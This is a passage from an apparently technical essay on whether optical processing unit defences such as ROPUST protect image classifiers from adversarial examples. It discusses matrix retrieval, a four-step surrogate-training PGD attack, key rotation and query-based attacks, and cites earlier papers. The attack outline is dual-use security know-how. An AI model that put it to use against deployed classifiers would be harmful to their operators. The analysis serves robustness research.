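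The claim that matching the outputs is not enough can therefore be true only of approximate matches, where two functions may have similar values but different slopes. This may have limited the retrieval algorithm, but the comparison may also have understated its performance. The model $U'=\alpha U+(1-\alpha)R$ measures how close the retrieved matrix is to $U$ entry by entry, and *ROPUST* does not mention undoing the harmless rotations first. If they remained, a good retrieval would look poor by this measure. An attack that combined the retrieved matrix with the real device's phases would also compute wrong gradients, as in the example. The direct test is to compute both the light and the gradient with the retrieved matrix, run PGD, and try the resulting images on the real OPU.

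One experiment suggests that a retrieved matrix can provide useful gradients. Giffon and Gribonval (2022), in *Compressive Clustering with an Optical Processing Unit*, measured the matrix of a real OPU and built a digital copy with a known derivative, which they used to cluster data by gradient descent. With 10-dimensional data, the results were almost as good as without the OPU. With 100 dimensions, the clustering error was 24% higher than that of a standard method, while a noise-free simulation showed no excess error. They suspect that the OPU's analog noise caused the difference. The defence has 512 inputs, so noise might hinder an attacker too, although averaging repeated measurements would reduce the noise.

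### Training a substitute

An attacker could also skip the matrix and train a differentiable network to imitate the OPU:

1. Send many binary inputs to the OPU and record the camera readings.
2. Train a surrogate to predict the readings, preferably in the form $|U's|^2$, starting from a retrieved matrix.
3. Run each image through the real OPU, and use the surrogate to compute the gradient.
4. Take a PGD step, and collect new readings near the current image to improve the surrogate where it matters.

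Nobody appears to have reported this attack on an OPU. The first defence paper says that attempts to build a reliable differentiable approximation failed, but the only two it tested were the DFA signal and the unrelated random matrix, neither of which was fitted to the device's readings. Taran and colleagues had already conceded in 2018 that an attacker who sees a secret layer's output could replace the layer with a trained differentiable one, but they assumed that the defender would keep that output hidden.

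The closest experiment is in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022). The attacker has the classifier's weights but never sees any output of the secret step that processes the image before classification. The attacker freezes the classifier and trains a replacement for the secret step, $h$, so that the classifier labels ordinary training images correctly. The attacker then runs PGD on this bypass network and uses the resulting images against the real one.

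The attack reduced the accuracy of the scheme in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* to 0% on CIFAR-10. It was less effective against Rusu and colleagues' own defence, which fits a small neural network to each image, starting from secret random weights, and classifies the image from that network's internal values. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the bypass attack reduced this defence's accuracy to 35%. The bypass network was 95% accurate on ordinary images but had no robustness of its own, so it didn't reproduce the real network's decision boundaries even though it matched its labels.

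That second result supports the caution about approximate matches. But an OPU should be easier to imitate, because its formula is simple and public and only the matrix entries are secret. An attacker with access to the device could also learn from its actual readings.

### The matrix as a key

Carlini and colleagues require a secret to be easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. The OPU meets the first condition better than the hardware in the preceding sections. Changing the laser's wavelength gives a new random matrix, and the owner then has to retrain only the classifier. For ROPUST, that would take about ten minutes.

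Redrawing the matrix would help against someone who had access once, such as a former employee. It would not stop an intruder who stays in the system, because retrieving the new matrix may be faster than retraining at the tested size. Old adversarial examples might also keep working, since the convolution layers stay the same. Neither paper tests how well examples built for one matrix transfer to another. An attacker without any access could simulate several random matrices, train a classifier on each and attack them all together. Rusu and colleagues tried a similar attack on their own defence, using ten surrogates with different keys, and the defence kept 76% accuracy. The corresponding accuracy for an OPU is unknown.

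Whether the matrix meets the second condition depends on what the attacker can access. Cappelli and colleagues point out that the matrix stays unknown even if an intruder takes over the host computer. But that computer sends the OPU its inputs and receives its readings, so the intruder would have all the access needed to retrieve the matrix. The white-box attack on ROPUST also assumes this access, because its forward pass runs through the real device.

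Cappelli and colleagues distinguish hidden parameters from hidden gradients. With a rounding step, the attacker can compute the whole function and lacks only a useful gradient. With an OPU, the attacker also lacks the millions of entries in the random matrix, which cannot be deduced from the design. This difference matters if the attacker cannot reach the device. An attacker with access can recover the entries with some measurements and computing time, and the drop in accuracy with a known matrix indicates that adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust merely because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

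In 2022 an OPU still needed a server rack, so a company would probably run it in a data centre and let customers submit images. An outside attacker might then see only the classifier's outputs. Extracting the matrix from class scores alone would be much harder, and nobody has reported trying. But the attacker may not need the matrix, since the best query-based attack on the first defence succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images without any knowledge of it.
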